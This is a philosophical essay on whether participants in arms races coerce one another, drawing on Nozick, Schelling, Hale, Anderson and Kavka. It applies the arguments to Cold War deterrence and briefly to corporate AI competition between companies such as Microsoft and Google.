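# Reciprocal coercion in arms races: who coerces whom when every participant is under pressure

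## Arms races, security dilemmas and the claim to have been forced

An arms race is a competitive buildup in which each party's effort gives the others a reason to increase theirs. The parties, or racers, are usually states, though companies can race too. The risks also fall on bystanders. Each racer tends to defend its own buildup by saying that the others' buildups left it no choice. Philosophers and political scientists have asked whether these claims are true, and whether they can all be true at once.

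The Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union is the usual example. In *Getting on the Road to Peace*, the philosopher Narveson (1985) imagined asking each superpower what its weapons were for. Each would say they were for defense against the other, and each would deny any aggressive intention. Narveson found this close to absurd, because if each state really believed that the other was arming only to defend itself, neither would have anything to defend against.

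Narveson argued that an arms race can last only if each side doubts the other's word. Suppose Jones mistrusts Smith and buys a revolver, but Smith is sure that Jones will never use it. Smith then has no reason to buy one, and seeing Smith unarmed should eventually persuade Jones to leave the revolver at home, so one-sided mistrust would fade. The superpowers' mistrust had lasted forty years, which suggests that it was mutual.

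This reasoning assumes that both parties are sincere. If Jones wants Smith's property and calls the revolver a precaution, Smith has good reason to arm, and both will still say they are arming for defense. They would say the same if both were frightened and had misread each other. Narveson accepted that evidence could rebut the presumption that a rival is rational and means no harm, but thought that Western governments had given it up too easily. They saw the client states around the Soviet border and the size of the Soviet forces, and concluded that Moscow wanted to dominate the world. But a country that had often been invaded might have wanted those client states as a buffer. The Soviet army had also withdrawn from Finland and Austria after the Second World War, which would be odd for a state seeking world domination. Narveson therefore asked Western readers to consider whether they were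 the threat, since they had taken "defensive" steps that did not look defensive from Moscow.

### The security dilemma

The mechanism behind that suggestion was already known as the security dilemma. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Herz (1950) began with groups that live side by side under no higher authority, a condition that writers on international politics call anarchy. Each group has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power. Its power makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst". Since no group ever feels entirely safe, the cycle continues. In Herz's account, one group's search for safety compels the others, even if its members never aimed it at anyone.

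The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at the same time and spoke of "Hobbesian fear", according to *To put oneself into the other fellow's place*, an article on Herz's thought. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, Butterfield (1950) observed that each side in a war sees only the enemy's sins. Much later, historians often find that both sides were half right, one too wilful and the other too proud, and that a "terrible predicament" had set them at cross-purposes. Butterfield pointed out that a nineteenth-century writer could foresee the great wars of the twentieth century without knowing which country would be the chief offender. He did not clear everybody of blame, since saints would hardly have fought such wars, but he thought ordinary greed and stubbornness were enough to cause war in such a predicament.

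Herz and Butterfield disagreed about the source of the security dilemma. Booth and Wheeler (2008) explain in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* that, for Herz, fear produced a structure of conflict in which groups must "kill or perish". Butterfield blamed an inability to enter into the other side's "counter-fear", to grasp that people who know their own intentions are peaceful can still frighten others. He saw no prospect that leaders would overcome this inability, but Herz was more hopeful. This difference affects how far the dilemma excuses leaders, because those who could have understood a rival's fear have a weaker excuse than those who could not.

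Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined the security dilemma as the situation in which many of the means a state uses to make itself safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. Britain, however, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy strong enough for that could also raid another country's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German fleet was an anti-British weapon, but he argued that Britain could hold German trade and colonies hostage in any quarrel, which made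 the British navy an "instrument of coercion" whether Britain intended it or not.

Reassuring words do little to help because, as Booth and Wheeler argue, the same weapon can serve attack and defense, and no government can fully know what another is thinking. For example, the George W. Bush administration described its missile defenses as protection against a limited attack by a state such as Iran or North Korea. Critics in potential target countries thought the United States could combine those defenses with its nuclear missiles in a disarming first strike.

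The severity of the dilemma depends on a state's position. Jervis compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions and still stop it. Austria, with strong powers on every side, would already be in grave danger by then, so it had to threaten or harm others to protect itself. A state that can survive a surprise need not match every weapon a rival builds, so it has less justification for claiming that the rival left it no choice.

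A sense of necessity can also come from how someone sets out the options. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. The memorandum favored building and, as Jervis remarks, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

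### Accusing and excusing

A government makes a coercion claim when it says that a rival's pressure forced it to arm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, coercion has "two different faces": it is a technique that one agent uses on another, and a kind of reason for which the other agent acts. A speaker can therefore use the claim to accuse the one who presses, to excuse the one who yields, or to do both. *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (Garnett 2018) lists the moral conclusions that people usually draw when A has coerced B: A has acted wrongly, B is not fully responsible for the act, and others should not hold B to a promise or consent that B gave under the pressure. Each conclusion is presumptive, so strong enough reasons can defeat it. Governments in an arms race mostly want to accuse the rival and excuse themselves.

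A claim to have been forced can accuse a coercer and excuse what the claimant did, but either can hold without the other. Kiener, in *Coercion*, describes a person who threatens to break your window unless you kill somebody. The threat wrongs you, and you may accuse the person who made it, but it does not excuse the killing, which is far too serious a wrong to commit to save a window. A captain who throws the cargo overboard in a storm has a good excuse, but the storm is not a coercer. Kiener notes that almost all theorists think only a person or group can coerce.

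A state that says "they forced us" to arm is both accusing its rival and excusing itself, and evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. In an arms race, either claim can be true without the other. A state may be right that its rival threatens it and still have no excuse for weapons that put millions of bystanders at risk, if the danger it faces is small compared with the danger it creates. Or it may have a sound excuse for arming, because nobody could reasonably expect it to stay defenseless, even though its rival is just as frightened and has done nothing to deserve an accusation.

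### The gunman and the baseline

Philosophers test their accounts of coercion on a robbery. In the version in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (Anderson 2008), a man with a gun says to a passerby, "Give me your wallet, or I'll shoot you." The proposal has two branches. The gunman will shoot if the passerby keeps the wallet and won't if he hands it over. A bookseller's proposal has the same structure, since the customer gets the book only if he pays.

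Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on how the outcome the recipient likes less compares with a baseline, the situation used to judge whether a proposal or an act makes someone worse off. People who keep their wallets ordinarily come to no harm, so being shot is worse than the baseline and the gunman is making a threat. People who pay nothing ordinarily get no book, so going without one is no worse than the baseline and the bookseller is making an offer, even if the price is outrageous.

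The robbery is an easy case because the plausible baselines agree. Robert Nozick, the philosopher whose 1969 article shaped the modern debate, gave an example in which they conflict. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day proposes to omit the next beating if the slave does a certain thing. Compared with what usually happens, which Kiener calls the statistical baseline, this is an improvement and therefore an offer. Compared with what morality requires, the moral baseline, it is a threat, since nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick let the recipient's preference decide between the two, and the slave prefers the moral one. The philosopher David Zimmerman instead compared the proposal with the situation the recipient would be in if the proposer were not interfering. On this view, an employer who prevents a destitute worker from leaving an island, and then offers work there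 for a pittance, makes a coercive offer, because the worker would have done better on the mainland.

An arms race is more like the case of the slave than the robbery, because whether it counts as coercion depends on the baseline. After twenty years of racing, another hundred missiles make the other side no worse off than it would be in the normal course of events, but much worse off than if the rival had never started to build. Applying a moral baseline requires first deciding whether states have a right to such weapons. The states' own preferences can't settle the matter either, since a state that would most like to be the only one with weapons could call any weapon in a rival's hands coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection to accounts that always defer to preference. On such accounts, a worker who would like to draw a salary for nothing would be a victim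 of coercion as soon as the employer threatened to fire shirkers.

The main dispute among theorists, which underlies the choice of baseline, is whether calling something coercion presupposes a judgment about rights or wrongs, as it does on moralized accounts. Garnett presents the case for moralized accounts through two pharmacists. A private pharmacist asks a fair $50 for a medicine that the customer urgently needs. A corrupt public pharmacist demands $50 for the medicine despite having a duty to dispense it free. Both customers have little choice but to pay, yet only the corrupt pharmacist seems to coerce, because the public pharmacist's customer had a right to free medicine. Defenders of non-moralized accounts reply, as Kiener reports, that a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces just as a robber does, but legitimately. They add that moralized accounts are circular,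 though they often admit that their own accounts cannot directly explain when coercion excuses a wrong. Garnett uses a moralized idea of coercion to decide who did wrong and who has an excuse, and a separate idea to describe how it is bad for people to live under someone else's will, even where nobody violates a right.

Whether coercion is defined in moral terms matters in practice to states in an arms race. On a moralized account, a state must show that its rival is acting wrongly before it can show that the rival is coercing it. It therefore cannot use the coercion to prove the wrong, which is what the two states disagree about. On a non-moralized account, coercion is easier to establish, perhaps on both sides, but establishing it does not settle who is to blame.

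Anderson also distinguishes accounts of coercion that look at how the victim's situation changes from those that look at the coercer's powers, activities and intentions. Anderson favors the second kind because coercion usually takes preparation; a gunman, for example, has to acquire a weapon, carry it and let people know about it. Building an arsenal fits this description fairly well, as does Jervis's remark about the British navy. Unlike the gunman, though, a state that arms out of fear may not demand anything.

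### Three questions and four answers

In a robbery only one party holds a gun, but in an arms race both do, and each can present itself as the victim. A party that says "they forced us" obscures three questions. Is there coercion at all if nobody has tied the weapons to a demand? If the parties are in the same position, do their claims cancel, so that neither can complain of the other? And who, if anyone, is the coercer?

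Theorists have given, or provided the basis for, four answers to the question of who coerces whom in an arms race. The first is that no one does, because the racers put pressure on one another without making the kind of conditional threat that coercion requires. The second is that every party is both coercer and victim, since a party under pressure can still put pressure on others. The third, from Kant's philosophy of right, is that the racers' complaints against one another cancel out, but bystanders' complaints stand. The fourth is that one side coerces and the other only responds. Political scientists who apply the deterrence model explain a race this way, while those who apply the spiral model explain it by mutual fear.

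The question matters for AI because companies developing the most advanced systems cite one another's progress as a reason not to slow down, and advocates of speed in the United States and China cite the other country's progress. If these claims are true, slowing down may require an arrangement that binds all the racers. If they are false, at least some of the racers could slow down on their own and have no excuse not to.

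## The view that no one in an arms race is a coercer

The simplest answer is that no one in an arms race coerces anyone. The participants frighten one another and upset one another's plans, but on this view they do not coerce, because none of them is trying to make the others build. A robber threatens his victim because he wants the wallet, but a state that builds missiles usually does not want its rival to build them too, and would be glad if the rival gave up.

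### Nozick's conditions applied to two racers

Nozick's 1969 article provides the most detailed test of this view. Nozick began with a definition of coercion by the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré and revised it in response to a series of counterexamples, which *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, sets out in order. The revised definition gives conditions for one party coercing another into *not* doing something. If racer B says that racer A forced it to build, then in Nozick's terms B is claiming that A coerced it into not holding back.

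To coerce B into building weapons, A must threaten to bring about some consequence if B holds back, and must know that it is making the threat. A gunman does this when he tells a passerby that he will shoot if the passerby keeps his wallet. Such a threat is hard to find in most arms races. If A builds its missiles whether or not B holds back, the missiles are not a penalty for restraint. A may announce that it will match whatever B builds, but that penalizes building, and if the announcement worked, B would have fewer missiles.

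Such an announcement may not even be a threat. Nozick distinguished threats from warnings using an employer who says the business will close if the workers vote for a union. This is a threat if the employer would rather stay open and commits to closing only to sway the vote, and a warning if the employer would prefer to close after such a vote and only wants the workers to know. The disputed case is an employer who would close anyway but announces it to sway the vote. Nozick's reasoning suggests that this is still a warning, because the wish to influence the workers explains the announcement but not the closure. A government that says it will match its rival's weapons, and would do so anyway for its own safety, is in much the same position.

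Nozick also requires that the threatened consequence make holding back substantially less attractive to B. He meant to exclude cases in which something else changes the victim's mind. A's missiles make holding back less attractive much as a threat would, since an unarmed B would be at A's mercy, but no threat by A has this effect.

In the definition Nozick started from, a coercer makes a threat in order to get the other party to comply. A fails this condition, and the failure is decisive, because A would prefer that B not build. If B adds another hundred missiles, A's own missiles become less useful and A has a reason to buy more.

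Nozick found this condition too strict, however. The handout gives the example of a robber who has bet that his victim will refuse to pay. The robber hopes for a refusal, and will carry out his threat if he gets one. If the victim pays out of fear, the robber has still coerced him, despite losing the bet. So A's preference for an unarmed B does not by itself prove that A is not coercing B.

In Nozick's revised condition, part of the coercer's reason for deciding on the consequence must be that it makes defiance worse for the victim. The robber with the bet meets this condition, since he has arranged matters so that refusing is worse than paying. A ordinarily does not, because it builds to protect itself or to gain an advantage. This makes holding back more dangerous for B, but as a side effect, and often an unwelcome one. The handout makes a similar distinction about people who arrange things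 so that somebody else's choice will turn out badly. The other person can fairly say something like "they forced me" if the purpose was to prevent that choice, but otherwise those who arranged things can answer that they were not forcing anyone.

B meets some of the remaining conditions more easily. One is that B gives up the option of holding back, which it does when it builds. Another is that B does so partly to avoid the consequence or make it less likely. Nozick worded this condition to exclude people who understand a threat but comply only because they do not want to upset the person making it. A frightened racer comes close to meeting it, because it builds to reduce a danger that A poses. A government that builds only to please its generals or arms manufacturers does not meet it, even if it says it is responding to its rival.

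To be coerced, B must also know that A has threatened it. Suppose a gunman shouts, "One more step, and you are dead!" and the hearer stops, thinking the shout was a warning about a loose rock overhead. The hearer was being cautious and did not give in to a threat. In an arms race, B often makes the opposite mistake and takes A's precautions for a threat. A has then made no threat for B to know about.

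The last condition is that B would be worse off holding back and suffering the consequence than complying and escaping it. Nozick added this to exclude cases like that of a man who says he will turn off his hearing aid if his companion says another word. That would make talking pointless, but it would not harm the companion. An unarmed state faces a far more serious danger, but B does not escape it by building missiles. A passerby who hands over a wallet can expect the gunman to leave, whereas a state that builds missiles still faces A's missiles, and probably more of them the following year. The economist Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, held that violence coerces only if the victim expects it and can avoid it "by accommodation", and B does not accommodate A by building missiles.

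Anderson sorts Nozick's conditions for coercion into those about the coercer and those about the person coerced. In an arms race, B meets several of the victim's conditions, since its options have become worse and it acts out of fear, but A meets almost none of the coercer's. This may be why "they forced us" can seem obviously true to one government and absurd to the other. Anderson thinks Nozick neglected the power a coercer needs, and someone who begins with that power may judge an armed state more severely.

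In *The Constitution of Liberty*, the economist Hayek (1960) also held that coercion requires a threat of harm and an intention to use that threat to bring about certain conduct, so that the coerced person's acts serve the coercer's purpose. B's missiles do not serve A's purpose. Hayek compared harm that is not meant to control another person's conduct to a natural calamity such as a fire or a flood.

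### What racers demand of each other

Participants in an arms race do make demands of each other, but they rarely demand that a rival build arms. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep an adversary from starting something, from "compellence", which aims to make an adversary do something. He noted that "coercion" covers both.

Deterrence and compellence differ mainly in who has to move first. A state can deter an invasion by laying a minefield, and nothing more happens unless the enemy advances. To compel an enemy, it usually has to start something and keep it up until the other side gives way. In June 1945, French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied plans, so President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley. The French depended on those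 supplies, so they withdrew.

To make a rival build weapons, a state would need compellence, because building requires the rival to act. Schelling pointed out that compellence needs a deadline and raises questions of where, what and how much. Truman's demand had a clear end point, but no state in an arms race tells its rival to build a certain number of missiles by a certain date. Each demands that the other not attack it or use a superior position to extract concessions. This is deterrence, and the other state can comply by doing nothing.

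Someone who thinks that no one in an arms race is a coercer can concede that A may coerce B in one respect, by deterring B from an attack it would otherwise have made. Mutual nuclear deterrence may involve this kind of coercion in both directions. But B's complaint is that A forced it to build weapons, and A has not demanded that B build them.

A might also demand that B stop building. Schelling observed that a threat meant to end something an adversary is already doing has some of the character of compellence. If B keeps building, the threat has failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists follow Nozick in holding that there is no coercion unless the victim gives in. Others also count failed attempts as coercion, but even they would have to say that A is coercing B to stop.

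Schelling's analysis also helps explain how deterrence can lead to a buildup that nobody demanded. "One more step and I shoot" gives people a reason to stop only if they believe they will be safe if they do. Schelling warned that an enemy who expects to be attacked regardless has more incentive to strike first. Likewise, if B does not believe that A will leave it alone, A's demand for restraint gives B little reason to stay unarmed. A may deserve criticism for this, since Schelling thought governments pay too little attention to telling an adversary what behavior will satisfy them. But A has not tried to make B build just by failing to reassure it.

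### Racers who want the rival to spend

Some participants in an arms race may want their rivals to build. Admirers of the American military buildup of the 1980s have sometimes said that its planners hoped to exhaust the Soviet economy. Suppose A develops a new bomber so that B will spend heavily on air defenses, and A chose the bomber partly because it makes holding back dangerous for B. That satisfies both versions of Nozick's condition about the coercer's reasons. B's spending also serves A's purpose, as Hayek's definition requires.

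Unlike a robber, who has to tell the victim what to do, a strategist of this kind has a reason to keep quiet, because a rival that knew the plan might refuse to go along with it. On Nozick's account, coercion requires a threat that the victim recognizes. A plan that works only while the victim is unaware of it looks more like manipulation, which Kiener distinguishes from coercion.

Whether B has a good complaint depends on whether it could safely have ignored the bomber. If so, B made an expensive mistake that A encouraged but did not force. If not, A deliberately made B choose between grave danger and ruinous expense, and B could justly accuse A of wronging it even if A never made an explicit threat. In that case, a strict reading of Nozick would excuse A too easily.

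Exploiting a rival's existing habits is milder than planning to exhaust it, though the two are easy to confuse. According to Balzer (2024), James Schlesinger, the American secretary of defense in the mid-1970s, believed that a wise competitor would exploit an opponent's self-damaging tendencies to secure an advantage. Balzer also describes the Soviet Union of that time as isolated from the global economy, with a fairly weak defense industry. Waste would have been costly for such a country. But if Soviet leaders were already inclined to overspend on certain weapons, an American strategist who took advantage of that habit did not force it on them. The stronger the habit was, the less the Soviet spending supports a claim of coercion.

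In February 2023, Microsoft announced a version of its search engine, Bing, that used technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*, an interview with Patel for The Verge, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he hoped Microsoft's innovation would make Google want to show that it could dance. He added, "And I want people to know that we made them dance."

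Later in the interview, Nadella said the contest suited Microsoft because its search business was already profitable but had a very small share of the market. Every user it won would add to its profits, while someone else would have "to play to protect it all". Bove (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*, put Google's share at around 93 percent and Bing's at slightly over 3 percent.

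Nadella said he wanted Google to respond, so one cannot defend Microsoft just by saying that a racer would prefer its rival to hold back. But he may not have wanted a response very much. Microsoft could have expected to win more of Google's users if Google had not responded, and his remark sounds at least as much like pride in having troubled a larger company as like a plan to make it spend money. Microsoft also did not threaten to do anything to Google if it held back. It was going to compete for Google's users whether or not Google responded, and Google had no right to keep them.

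A shop that cuts its prices can, in an ordinary sense, "make" the shop across the street cut them too. Few people would call that coercion, even if the first shopkeeper wanted the rival to react. Coercion also requires a threat, or at least a danger that the racer creates in order to produce the reaction.

Microsoft also put less pressure on Google's business than the remark suggests. In October 2023 Fortune (2023) described Bing as still a minor player in search, and The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) reported that Nadella now called his challenge "exuberance". Google could not have known in February how little business it would lose. Bove reported that it had been on a "code red" since ChatGPT's launch the previous November, so its alarm may well have been sincere, but Nadella's boast is poor evidence that Google had no choice.

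Evidence about aims can therefore refute the view that no one in an arms race is a coercer, at least in particular cases. Government planning papers from the time would be better evidence than speeches, because an official giving a speech may boast of having provoked a rival or deny having meant to.

### A danger that nobody intended

Another objection is that A's aims do not matter. If B will be conquered unless it arms, it has no acceptable alternative, whatever A intended. Several theorists of coercion give weight to the victim's alternatives. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, as Kiener reports, thought that even an offer can coerce if it rearranges people's options so that they must comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for treatment that would save a child's life, but only if the child's mother has sex with him. Feinberg did not require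 the millionaire to have had any control over the mother's situation. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti holds that a threat coerces if it would make people unacceptably worse off, as judged by an objective list of needs. A state's survival might well involve such needs.

These accounts support B less than they seem to. The millionaire uses the mother's desperation to get her to do what he wants, and Olsaretti is writing about threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a fuller definition from Feinberg, in which the coercer makes a threat and actively intervenes in the victim's options so that the victim cannot both refuse the demand and avoid the harm. If A makes no demand that B could satisfy by building missiles, A is not using B's fear to get them built. In that case no one is coercing B, even though B, like the captain in the storm, has no acceptable alternative.

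B can plead necessity or self-defense instead. People who plead necessity say that what they did was the lesser evil in an emergency, as when a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin. People who plead self-defense say that they had to protect themselves from an attack. Neither plea implies that somebody else wanted them to act as they did. The hiker accuses no one, and a mugging victim who fights back accuses the mugger of the attack but not of wanting a fight, since the mugger would have preferred a victim who gave in. A state that arms against a rival is more like the victim who fights back than the one who hands over the wallet.

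B's defenders might reply that this dispute is only about a word. Kiener notes that some theorists deny that there is a single concept of coercion, so B could say that it suffered only the kind that excuses its conduct. Those who think no racer is a coercer could accept this, as long as B stops using the word to accuse A. Governments would find that hard in practice, since they usually want to accuse their rival as well as excuse themselves.

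A may still be at fault in other ways. A driver who speeds through a crowded street and makes pedestrians jump aside is reckless, but he has not coerced them, because he did not care where they went. A state is open to the same criticism if it built weapons when it could easily have seen how they would look to its rival. The rival can complain of recklessness without showing that anyone wanted it to build weapons too.

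### What remains of the excuse

Without a coercer to blame, B has to base its excuse on the danger it faced. The danger must have been real, or B must at least have had good reason to believe it was. It must also have been serious enough to excuse what B did, so a state that fears invasion has a better excuse for imposing risks on others than one that fears a loss of prestige.

B must also explain why it had to build new missiles. Nozick raised a related puzzle and left it unsolved. If someone forces you to do something that you can do in only two ways, did that person also force you to do it in the way you chose? A's missiles may have forced B to do something about its safety, but B might have done so by finding an ally, protecting its existing forces against a surprise attack, or negotiating. If one of these would have worked without unacceptable drawbacks, necessity does not excuse the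 new missiles.

If A would prefer that B did not build, A may be willing to give something up in return, perhaps some of its own weapons. A robber, by contrast, has no interest in an agreement that lets the victim keep the wallet. So the preference that clears A of coercion also suggests that B could have negotiated, an option that a robbery victim lacks. Negotiation may be worthless if A insists on staying ahead, or if B cannot check that A is keeping its side of the agreement. But B should be able to say what it proposed and why it could not rely on A's answer.

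Pleas of necessity are also easier to reconcile than accusations. B's excuse does not depend on A having done wrong, so A can offer the same excuse for its own weapons, and both may be right. Each government would then be correct if it said that it had to build weapons, but wrong if it added that the other had coerced it.

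## The view that every party coerces and is coerced

In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, the lawyer and economist Hale (1923) argued that people who deal with one another in a market nearly always coerce one another, the weak as well as the strong. If the same is true of arms races, each government can truthfully say that its rival is coercing it. But on Hale's view, this would not show that the rival was in the wrong, because coercion is not always wrong.

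### Owners, workers and customers

Hale was reviewing a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to enforce contracts and stop people from compelling one another, but otherwise to leave the economy mostly alone. Hale thought such an economy was full of coercion, even though it looks nearly free of it, and he started with property. The law forbids strangers to use an owner's things even peacefully, whereas Carver had written that a government protecting property merely stops people from using force against the owner. The owner can lift this prohibition for anyone, on almost any terms. Someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is paying the owner to lift it.

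A worker with no property has more at stake. The law forbids the worker to eat food that belongs to someone else, and in a settled country nearly all food belongs to someone. The land needed to grow food and the equipment needed to make goods for sale have owners too. The worker therefore needs money, and can get it only by doing what some employer wants. Hale concluded that the law of property coerces people into working for wages. An employer can put more pressure on a worker who would struggle to find another employer.

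But workers can also refuse to work, and customers can keep their money. An employer has to pay workers enough to keep them fit for work. If he pays more, he is either being generous or giving in to them because he fears they will leave. Hale contrasted the employer who gives in with an owner who grudgingly feeds his slaves because hungry slaves work badly. The slave owner is yielding to a fact of nature, but the employer is yielding to people who can hurt him if they don't get higher wages. "What else is 'coercion'?" Hale asked. He described each person's income as the price that others pay him for not using his coercive weapons. Both these weapons and incomes are very unequal.

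Most people would object that an employer who offers a wage is making a promise, not a threat. Hale replied with the example of a driver who says to a pedestrian, in effect, "Pay me a thousand dollars and I will take care not to run you over." The driver offers something helpful, yet most people would call this a threat, partly because drivers already have a duty to take care. But if coercion means demanding payment for not violating a legal duty, the law forbids all private coercion by definition. If the duty is a moral one, the definition has the circularity that critics find in moralized accounts. Hale therefore preferred to use the word without moral judgment, and warned that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it."

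In *The Economy as a System of Power and Its Legal Bases*, a long study of Hale's thought, Samuels (1973) observed that Hale used "coercion" as a completely neutral term but that hardly anyone can read it without emotion. Governments in an arms race seldom try to read it neutrally.

### From markets to arms races

Racers resemble Hale's owners and workers in that each can make things worse for the others and gets better treatment because of it. Hale also rejected a defense that racers often use, that they build for their own protection and not to influence anyone. He considered a man who plans to enter a business because he wants to, then accepts money to stay out of it. Many people would deny that the man coerced the payer, since he had his own reasons for entering. Hale thought they were really judging that he deserved the money. Similarly, a state that accepts concessions for giving up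 some of its missiles has coerced its rival in Hale's sense, even if it built them purely for safety.

Racer B's buildup is more like workers forming a union than like an employer paying the wages that workers press for. The employer's power gives workers a strong reason to organize, but the employer does not want a union, just as racer A does not want B to have missiles. Hale used the word "counter-coercion" for the pressure that workers put on owners, and a state that arms against a rival is acquiring the means of counter-coercion. Racers use their weapons to coerce restraint, and sometimes concessions, from each other.

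The analogy is weakest on law. The owner of a loaf of bread has power over a hungry worker because the police and courts will act against the worker for taking it. In a race between states, no police or courts enforce either side's claims. Hale mentioned one weapon that does not depend on the law, the workers' power to withhold their labor, and a state's missiles are more like that. But the law allows workers to stop work and forbids them to burn down the factory, and nobody can reliably impose such a limit on two great powers.

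The lack of a common government also makes the coercion harder to remedy. Hale wanted people to recognize coercion in markets partly to show them that governments could redistribute the power to coerce. He did not think this would end constraint, because officials or a union that took control of a factory from its owner would only take over the power to constrain others. But some constraints leave people freer to act. Traffic police, for example, make it easier for everyone to get around by restricting drivers.

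An enforced limit on missiles might do the same for states. But a city already has a government that can hire traffic police, while rival states would first have to agree on who would enforce the limit, or enforce it against each other. Companies racing in the same country are closer to Hale's case, because one government can enforce a limit on all of them.

Hale touched on rival governments at the end of his article. A government's economic decisions affect many foreigners, who have no say in them and so ask their own governments to press their interests. Hale thought the resulting disputes contained "the most fertile seeds of modern warfare", but he did not explain how governments with no authority above them might settle these disputes.

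### Four places to look for coercion

Hale thinks anyone who can make trouble for someone else has some power to coerce, while Anderson thinks coercion takes much more power. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson combines his distinction between theories about the coercer and theories about the victim with the distinction between moralized and non-moralized accounts. This gives four groups of theories, each of which would raise a different question about an arms race.

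| | Focus on the party under pressure | Focus on the party applying it |
|---|---|---|
| Moralized | Is B worse off than it has a right to be? | Is A doing or threatening something wrong? |
| Non-moralized | Is B worse off than it would normally expect to be? | Does A have power over B, and is A using it to constrain B? |

Suppose a state in an arms race is coerced if its rival leaves it worse off than it has a right to be. Each side in a nuclear arms race then coerces the other if every state has a right to live without the danger of annihilation, but neither does if every state has a right to whatever weapons it thinks it needs for defense. One side can coerce the other without being coerced itself only if their rights differ, for example because one of them promised in a treaty not to build the weapons.

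If we instead judge coercion by what each side would normally expect, a state may be coercing its neighbor when it first starts to arm. Once the race has become routine, further arming is not coercive unless the race suddenly speeds up.

A moralized theory that focuses on the coercer makes it easier to conclude that only one side is coercing. If A is preparing for conquest and B is preparing to resist, A is threatening something wrong and B probably isn't. But if both threaten to kill millions of civilians in retaliation, both may be coercers, even if neither would ever start a war.

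Anderson's own theory is non-moralized and concentrates on the coercer, a combination he found almost nobody had tried. He points out that a child with a toy water pistol could meet most of Nozick's conditions for being a coercer, since the child can make a threat, want it to work and believe that it will. But only someone with a real gun, or a convincing imitation, can coerce anybody. Anderson also asks why victims ever give in. Once a victim has refused, carrying out the threat usually leaves the coercer worse off, so a victim who knew this would have little reason to comply. Anderson answers that coercers are usually much stronger than their victims. A coercer who can hurt someone badly and lose little by it may well do so, even for no good reason, which makes refusing risky.

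He has a separate reason for leaving morality out of the definition. A state may stop a private group that uses threats to advance a noble cause, and the group's use of threats justifies this. To explain that justification, we need a word for what the group has in common with a robber and with the state itself, whatever their purposes.

Anderson's (2010) theory of coercion makes it harder to say that every racer is a coercer. According to *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, a coercer creates or exploits a significant difference in power, and the other party can neutralize that power by defending itself or by making "coercive retaliatory threats". In a lopsided race, then, the stronger side may be coercing the weaker one without being coerced in return. In an even race, each side may have neutralized the other's power, so neither coerces the other. Those who think that every racer coerces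 need an example in which two equally powerful states constrain each other.

### Mutual nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence is the best example. Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* describes a superpower, N, that believes only the threat of nuclear retaliation can reliably stop its rival from attacking it with nuclear weapons or using them to blackmail its way to world domination. Kavka describes the situation from N's side, but the rival could say the same about N. Each side demands that the other not attack, threatens to retaliate if it does, and complies with the other's demand by not attacking. Unlike in a buildup, both sides make their threats and demands explicit.

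Whether the two threats neutralize each other depends on what they are for. If A demands a province from B and threatens a nuclear strike, B can threaten to strike back. A's threat then loses most of its force, because carrying it out would start a war that could destroy A. But if A only threatens to retaliate after an attack, B cannot neutralize that threat so easily, because B would already have struck and A would have much less left to lose. B might keep some missiles in reserve to discourage retaliation, so the difference is a matter of degree. Still, two equally armed states can deter each other from attacking even when neither can extort anything from the other.

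Nozick's and Anderson's accounts differ on whether a threat coerces a state that never wanted to attack. On Nozick's account, such a state has not complied with the threat, because the threat has to be part of the reason for its restraint. Anderson thinks the criminal law coerces even the many people who would not commit murder if it were legal, because it threatens them in order to constrain what they do. By this reasoning, each superpower coerces the other even if both are peaceful. A peaceful state has little reason to complain about being forbidden to do something it never wanted to do, but it can more reasonably complain about living with the danger of an accident or of a threat made in error.

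Kavka's main interest is whether such threats are wrong. If the rival destroyed N in a surprise attack, N would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might wipe out the human race. But N cannot safely bluff, since spies or leaks would probably reveal the bluff. So to deter the attack, N must intend to do something it knows would be wrong.

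Most philosophers have assumed that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. Kavka argues that deterrence can be an exception. To prevent an attack, N forms the intention to retaliate, and if this works, N never has to act on it. Kavka thinks N is right to form the intention when the stakes are this high and it is very likely to work. He also concludes, paradoxically, that a perfectly rational and moral government could not form it, because such a government could not sincerely intend to do something it saw conclusive reasons not to do. He admits that few real situations may fit his description, since bluffing will usually be promising, but notes that writers on nuclear strategy often say deterrence requires a real intention to retaliate.

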